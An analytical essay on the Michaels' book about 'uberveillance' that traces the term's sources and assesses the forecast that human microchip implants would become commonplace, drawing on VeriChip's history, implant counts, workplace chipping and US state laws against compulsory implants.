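MG Michael coined the word "uberveillance" in May 2006, at the end of a guest lecture at Wollongong on the consequences of innovation. A former student asked where all this surveillance was heading. MG Michael (2016) recalls in *Introduction* that he wanted one word for Big Brother, implants, satellite positioning, dataveillance, the thirteenth chapter of Revelation and Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or superior human being.

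Dataveillance is Roger Clarke's 1988 term for the systematic monitoring of people through their personal data. A tax office does this when it matches its files against bank records. The Michaels say that uberveillance could not exist without dataveillance, because a signal from an implant means little until somebody links it to a file. Uberveillance adds a source of data that goes wherever the person goes. The Michaels describe the ultimate form of uberveillance as Big Brother "on the inside looking out".

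The religious source of the fear is Revelation 13, in which a beast makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody without it may buy or sell. A reader who takes the passage seriously finds a payment chip in the hand uncomfortably similar to the mark. The likeness explains why some people would refuse a chip, but it isn't evidence that anyone will impose one.

The other sources are about power and bureaucracy. MG Michael applied Ellul's idea of "technique", the pursuit of maximum efficiency by every available method, to surveillance. He had also been reading Kafka, who complained in a letter to Milena Jesenská that people who communicate by machine are feeding ghosts. He found a distrust of designed utopias in Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*.

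The most useful claim here is that constant surveillance can still misinform, because being everywhere is not the same as knowing everything. Michael and Michael (2007) argued this in *A Note on Überveillance*. In *Uberveillance*, Michael and Michael (2009) added that the context would mostly be missing, and quoted Marcus Wigan's remark that "context is all".

Suppose a woman, Anna, has a chip, and a reader at the door of an addiction clinic records her at six o'clock every Tuesday evening for a year. The records are accurate but don't include why she was there. Her insurer sees them, concludes that she is in treatment and raises her premium, when in fact she cleans the offices. More data of the same kind would make the mistake worse, because fifty visits look more like a course of treatment than five do. A chip that located her more precisely would not help either, because cleaners also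 go into consulting rooms.

A phone in Anna's bag could have produced the same false record, but she could have left the phone at home. One could also reply to the Michaels that if the trouble is missing context, the insurer could ask for the clinic's payroll too, which would clear Anna by looking further into her life. The danger of error is therefore only part of the case against uberveillance, because even a system that made no errors would leave her with nowhere to go unobserved.

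### Other warnings, and what to do about them

The Michaels' broadest fear is that people will lose control over their own lives. Masters and Michael illustrate this with five rights that Simson Garfinkel and colleagues had proposed for buyers of tagged goods: to know that a tag is there, to have it removed or disabled, to have an alternative, to know what it stores, and to know when, where and why someone reads it. Someone who asks for an implant presumably knows it is there, but the other rights are much harder to exercise. Removal requires another cut, and the bearer has no real way to check that a chip has been disabled or to notice when a reader scans it.

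Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Masters and Michael imagine the authorities issuing speeding fines based on records from a chip that pays road tolls. They cite a real case in which a rental company used GPS data to bill a family for taking a car out of state.

Governments have added to the pressure through their security policies since September 11, 2001. In the book's fourth chapter, the Michaels question the speed of new schemes and point out that international criminal groups can adopt the same technologies. Masters and Michael make what may be the most important argument here, that a voluntary scheme is of little use to a government because its records would be incomplete and the people it most wanted to find would presumably not volunteer. A government that wanted implants for security would therefore have a strong reason to make them compulsory, though Masters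 and Michael note that most people think compulsory chipping highly unlikely.

The book offers less support for its other warnings. In the epilogue, the Michaels ask how unremitting surveillance affects the mental health of the people under it, which is a reasonable worry, but they don't report a finding. They also expect society to split into haves and have-nots. MG Michael later described three groups: people with a physical connection to the network, people content with phones, and people who live off the grid. The preface even includes warnings of virtual pandemics and human extinction. It is hard to see how a tag that only returns a code could lead to either, and these predictions make the more sober warnings easier to dismiss.

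The Michaels insist that they are not "neo-Luddites" and do not want to stop science. In the thirteenth chapter, *The Socio-Ethical Implications of Automatic Identification and Location Services*, they argue that new products arrive faster than citizens can absorb their implications. They want public debate, product standards and government-backed regulation. In her thesis, Katina Michael gave engineers some of the responsibility, arguing that they should treat ethics as part of inventing or patenting a device even when they are racing to be first to market. That is a lot to ask of an engineer whose employer may be beaten to market, so regulation would probably have to be the main safeguard.

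Masters and Michael are more specific, saying that life-saving services must stay voluntary and that commercial data mining should be limited. They also call for compatible readers and an agreed place on the body for the chip, so that a hospital can find and read it in an emergency. Such standards would make implants safer for patients but also easier for everyone else to read. While every manufacturer has its own system, a stranger's reader often can't read the chip.

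## How was the book received, and has its forecast held up?

The book seems to have received very few reviews. The publisher's page carries two testimonials, one written by Katina Michael herself and the other excerpted from G. Mick Smith's review in *Computing Reviews*. Smith calls the book "an important corrective to the idea that technology operates in a vacuum" and praises it for drawing on philosophy, religion, law and economics, among other fields.

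Smith also places the book in a tradition of writers including Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Gates. Mumford and Ellul warned about what technology does to societies, while Kurzweil and Gates are better known for their enthusiasm. In the preface, the Michaels side with Mumford and Ellul. Publishers tend to quote the most favorable sentences of a review, so the excerpt is weak evidence of Smith's overall opinion. It also doesn't mention the forecast about implants.

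### Who took up the ideas

Most of the easily traced later use of the book comes from the Michaels and people who worked with them. *Location and Tracking of Mobile Devices* (Michael and Clarke, 2013) cites a 2009 work by the Michaels, presumably this book, as a source that a few people have had chips implanted to open doors. Katina Michael co-wrote both works, so the citation doesn't show that outsiders read the book.

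Her co-author, Roger Clarke, evidently took "uberveillance" seriously, although he had coined "dataveillance" and could easily have dismissed another term as unnecessary. *What is Überveillance?* (Clarke, 2010) criticised governments for letting their agencies buy whatever monitoring technology the marketers promoted, and companies for imposing similar schemes on employees and customers. However, Clarke was a colleague of the people who had proposed the idea, and his article appeared directly after one by the Michaels in the same issue of a magazine.

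Michael and Michael (2014) then edited *Uberveillance and the Social Implications of Microchip Implants*, a 509-page collection of case studies, literature reviews and ethnographies, which IGI Global released in September 2013. It includes MG Michael's interview with Clarke (2014). The collection shows that other researchers were willing to write about the subject, though editors tend to invite contributors who already think it matters.

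A doctoral thesis in law at Leiden University is better evidence of independent interest. *Privacy-invading technologies* (Klitou, 2012) devoted a chapter to implantable chips and drew on papers by Katina Michael and her colleagues. One of these papers described a 2006 experiment in which a man carried a GPS receiver for two weeks. It recorded his position every three seconds, which was enough to build a detailed profile of where he lived, worked and met people.

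Klitou went further than the Michaels on policy, arguing that the precautionary principle would put any widespread use of implants on hold until people understood the consequences for privacy and knew how to deal with them. He was also more careful about the claim that implants would divide society into haves and have-nots. He pointed out that RFID is cheap and easy to use, so few people would go without a chip because they couldn't afford one. He saw a danger that people who refused a chip would be at a growing disadvantage without legal protection. His warning is better than the Michaels' because he identifies who would lose out and what legislators could do.

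The meaning of "uberveillance" loosened with use. Four years after the book, Michael and Clarke defined it primarily as combining data from different times and different kinds of surveillance. They applied it to companies that merge a phone's location records with consumer profiles, which requires no implant.

Michael, Roussos and colleagues (2010), in *Planetary-scale RFID services in an age of uberveillance*, even used "uberveillance" for something a business might want. In a supply chain, they wrote, it means being able to follow an item, or the person handling it, from the producer to the end user. They suggested that this would one day give a firm "a type of divine omnipresent view" of its operations. Within about a year, Katina Michael, the paper's lead author, had used the word to describe both a threat to freedom and a selling point.

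Defined this broadly, uberveillance is hard to distinguish from dataveillance. The Michaels answer that uberveillance deliberately combines every kind of surveillance to track a person's identity and location continuously and in real time. But dataveillance was already systematic and deliberate, so the new term's real addition is live location, which is useful but also available from a phone.

### What the forecast committed them to

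In their forecast for 2020, Michael and Michael write that "implantable devices will become commonplace" before too long, but they give no number or firm date.

The only target date Michael and Michael offer is 2020, so it seems fair to ask whether identification implants were common by then and whether they have become more common since. A defender of the book could say that the forecast could still come true, but without a deadline it could never be proved wrong.

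The wording is also too broad, because "implantable devices" includes pacemakers and hearing implants. Millions of people have these, but they were already common when the book came out, so counting them would make the forecast true but uninformative. They also aren't meant for identification, and Klitou excludes them from his definition of an implantable chip.

Brain implants should also be counted separately. A device that records nerve signals raises the question of who may see a person's neural data, which American legislators have begun to treat as a separate subject. The law firm Cooley (2026) counted nine bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Progress with brain implants may support the Michaels' more distant speculation about the electrophorus, but it doesn't show that people want a chip instead of a bank card.

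### The end of VeriChip

VeriChip was the book's main commercial example, and its maker withdrew it about a year after publication. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the chip in 2004 as a way for medical staff to find a patient's records, according to Route Fifty's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026). In 2007 the American Medical Association concluded that such chips might make care safer and more efficient, but press reports that year linked similar chips to cancer in laboratory animals. In 2008 Microsoft agreed to let VeriChip customers export their records to its HealthVault service.

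The company bought another firm in 2009 and renamed itself PositiveID. In 2010 it stopped selling the VeriChip because sales were poor. Klitou describes its next project, the GlucoChip, which combined the tag with a sensor to measure glucose in the body. It would have been primarily a medical device, though it also carried an identification number.

In 2012 PositiveID sold the chip business to VeriTeQ, a company owned by PositiveID's former chief executive, Scott Silverman. JAMM Technologies acquired it in 2016 and planned to work with makers of medical implants, using the tags to identify their products. The Michaels describe a progression from labels on objects to chips in people, but VeriChip moved in the opposite direction, from identifying people to identifying the devices implanted in them.

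The Michaels' account of innovation probably explains VeriChip's failure better than their forecast does. A chip could help an unconscious patient only if the hospital had a reader and had joined the company's scheme. Hospitals had little reason to join while hardly any patients had chips, and patients had little reason to pay for a chip that most hospitals couldn't read. Banks had got around the same problem with hybrid cards, but VeriChip could not, even with a regulator's approval, encouragement from doctors and a deal with Microsoft.

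### Fifty thousand volunteers

Reliable counts of people with identification implants are scarce. *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (Carnegie Council, 2024) gives the best recent figure, more than 50,000 worldwide, or roughly one person in 160,000. This round number may well be too low, but even at ten times that figure, implants would be far from common. The total for 2020 was presumably smaller.

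Sweden has probably come closest to what the Michaels imagined. People there have used implants to enter gyms, carry train tickets and store emergency contact details. The Swedish company Biohax had installed about 4,000 chips by 2017, according to *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers* (Gioino, 2026). At Epicenter, a business centre in Stockholm, workers could use their implants to open doors, operate copiers and pay for lunch.

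In 2017, Three Square Market, a Wisconsin technology company, became one of the first American employers to offer chip implants to its staff. Volunteers could use them to open doors, log in to computers and buy snacks from the vending machine. Route Fifty describes the "chip party" at which employees received the $300 devices.

The scheme worked, but it doesn't seem to have led to much. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that some companies were giving employees implants for access to buildings, company accounts and vending machines, nearly the same uses as nine years earlier. A technology on its way to becoming commonplace would normally have gained new uses by then.

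Payment by implant has been demonstrated for even longer. VeriChip's parent company presented a payment chip called VeriPay in Paris in 2003. Klitou explains that a shop would scan the customer's arm or hand, and the customer would then type in a PIN. This would have been little quicker than using a card.

In 2012 Klitou also recalled a 1998 article in *Time* predicting that a parent might soon be able to send money to a chip under a daughter's skin, and asked whether this would come true within ten years. By 2022 enthusiasts had shown that it could be done. One sent a euro's worth of bitcoin from a chip in his hand in 2015, and a Danish company, BiChip, connected its implant to a cryptocurrency a few years later. These examples still fall well short of the forecast, which requires ordinary bank customers to use such chips.

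### Laws against compulsory chips

Legislators have been busier than employers. Wisconsin passed the first American law against compulsory chipping in 2006, and Gioino lists twelve more states that had followed by early 2026, among them California, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah. Washington then joined them. Its governor signed a bill on March 11, 2026 that bars employers from requiring workers to have a chip, pressing them to accept one or even asking. It took effect on June 11 and exempts medical devices, as LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) reports. (LexisNexis counts "at least 11" earlier states where Gioino has thirteen, probably because they differ on which laws are similar enough to include.)

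The penalties and scope vary. In Alabama an employer who breaks the law commits a felony. Nevada goes further than the other states by also restricting voluntary chipping. The wording that the Carnegie Council quotes forbids only setting up a voluntary implant programme or taking part in someone else's, so a hobbyist who injects a chip at home might not be breaking the law.

None of this responded to actual cases. The Carnegie Council knew of no American employer that had forced workers to get a chip, and Gioino reported in March 2026 that no American company required one. Brianna Thomas, the Washington representative who sponsored her state's bill, called it a "thoroughly preemptive strike". Her colleague Joel McEntire thought it an overreaction, and objected in particular that managers could no longer raise the subject with their staff. Thomas replied that a conversation an employer starts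 can easily turn into coercion.

Thomas has the stronger argument. Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar at Marquette University, told Gioino that workers may wonder whether their jobs are at risk if they decline an "optional" implant. However, Washington's law applies only to employers, so it does not cover the compulsory government schemes that worried Masters and Michael.

The laws can't explain why so few people have implants. Most of them don't restrict voluntary implants, and few people have one even in Sweden, where they are more widely accepted. There is also no sign that the book prompted the legislation. Thomas said she got the idea from an article about a similar bill in Arkansas. The Michaels feared that new products would arrive faster than society could respond, but many legislatures acted on implants before there was much of a product.

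### Identification from outside the body

The forecast was much more accurate about what the technology would do than about where it would be. In the preface, Michael and Michael say that the cases in the twelfth chapter, which include wearable computers, electronic wallets and location services, all point to applications that can identify, locate and track a person. By 2020 an ordinary smartphone did all of this.

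A phone is also far better for tracking people than the kind of implant the book describes. According to Michael and Clarke, a mobile device reports its presence to the network about ten times a second, and the network can usually locate it to within 50 to 100 metres in a city. They add that accuracy varies widely, and that tests in Johannesburg found it ranged from 200 to 1,400 metres. The satellite receiver in many phones can be more accurate. Klitou says an implant can usually be read from about 20 centimetres away, and from a metre at most. Anyone who wanted to track people by their implants would have to install readers all over a city, whereas the phone network already exists and its customers pay for it.

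People can leave a phone at home, but not an implant or a face. Face recognition needs no surgery, can work without the person's knowledge, and works on everyone who walks past a camera, not only on the few who have volunteered for a chip. In 2012 Klitou thought that a chip reader beside a security camera might be a more practical way to follow someone than face recognition software, provided that the organisations holding the data could coordinate, but he could not have known how much the software would improve.

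Employers have likewise found ways to monitor workers from outside the body. *Your Brain Clocks In* (Gelman, 2026) cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's 2023 report on SmartCap, an Australian company that puts brain-wave sensors into hard hats and baseball caps to check that workers are awake. More than 5,000 companies in industries such as mining, trucking and rail were using the sensors. Amazon patented a wristband in 2017 that would nudge warehouse workers to move their hands more efficiently, and during the pandemic it installed sensors that sounded an alarm when workers came within six feet of each other.

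Washington's law would not cover the wristband, because it sits on the skin, not under it. Jessica Vitak, who studies workplace surveillance at the University of Maryland, told Gioino that a bracelet would be less invasive, but she would still ask whether the employee could refuse it. The Michaels had a similar worry, but by concentrating on implants, they may have directed attention to the least likely form of the problem.

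RFID has become a common way to identify people, but not through implants. Klitou cites figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, showing that identifying people made up 56 per cent of all business use of RFID in 2009, the year the book came out. None of this involved implants. Only 3 per cent of businesses used RFID at all, according to the published version of Klitou's chapter, *Human-Implantable Microchips*. Governments and road operators also adopted RFID for passports and toll tags despite protests, as The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification* notes, while the tagging of individual items in shops was still at a fairly early stage.

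That slow progress in shops supports the Michaels' most clearly correct prediction, that the bar code would survive. A year after the book, Michael, Roussos and colleagues conceded that the industry had been wrong to sell RFID as a replacement for bar codes. Companies found the equipment expensive, lacked people who could run it and worried that it would soon be out of date.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of both predictions. Governments needed hundreds of millions of people to carry a machine-readable health record, which gave promoters of implants a very strong argument for them. A Swedish company, DSruptive Subdermals, put a COVID-19 certificate on a chip, and its managing director, Hannes Sjöblad, demonstrated it in 2021 with the chip in his own arm. The company did not offer it for sale. When Sjöblad scanned his arm with a phone, the screen showed a QR code, the same square type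 of bar code that other people were already showing on paper or on their phones.
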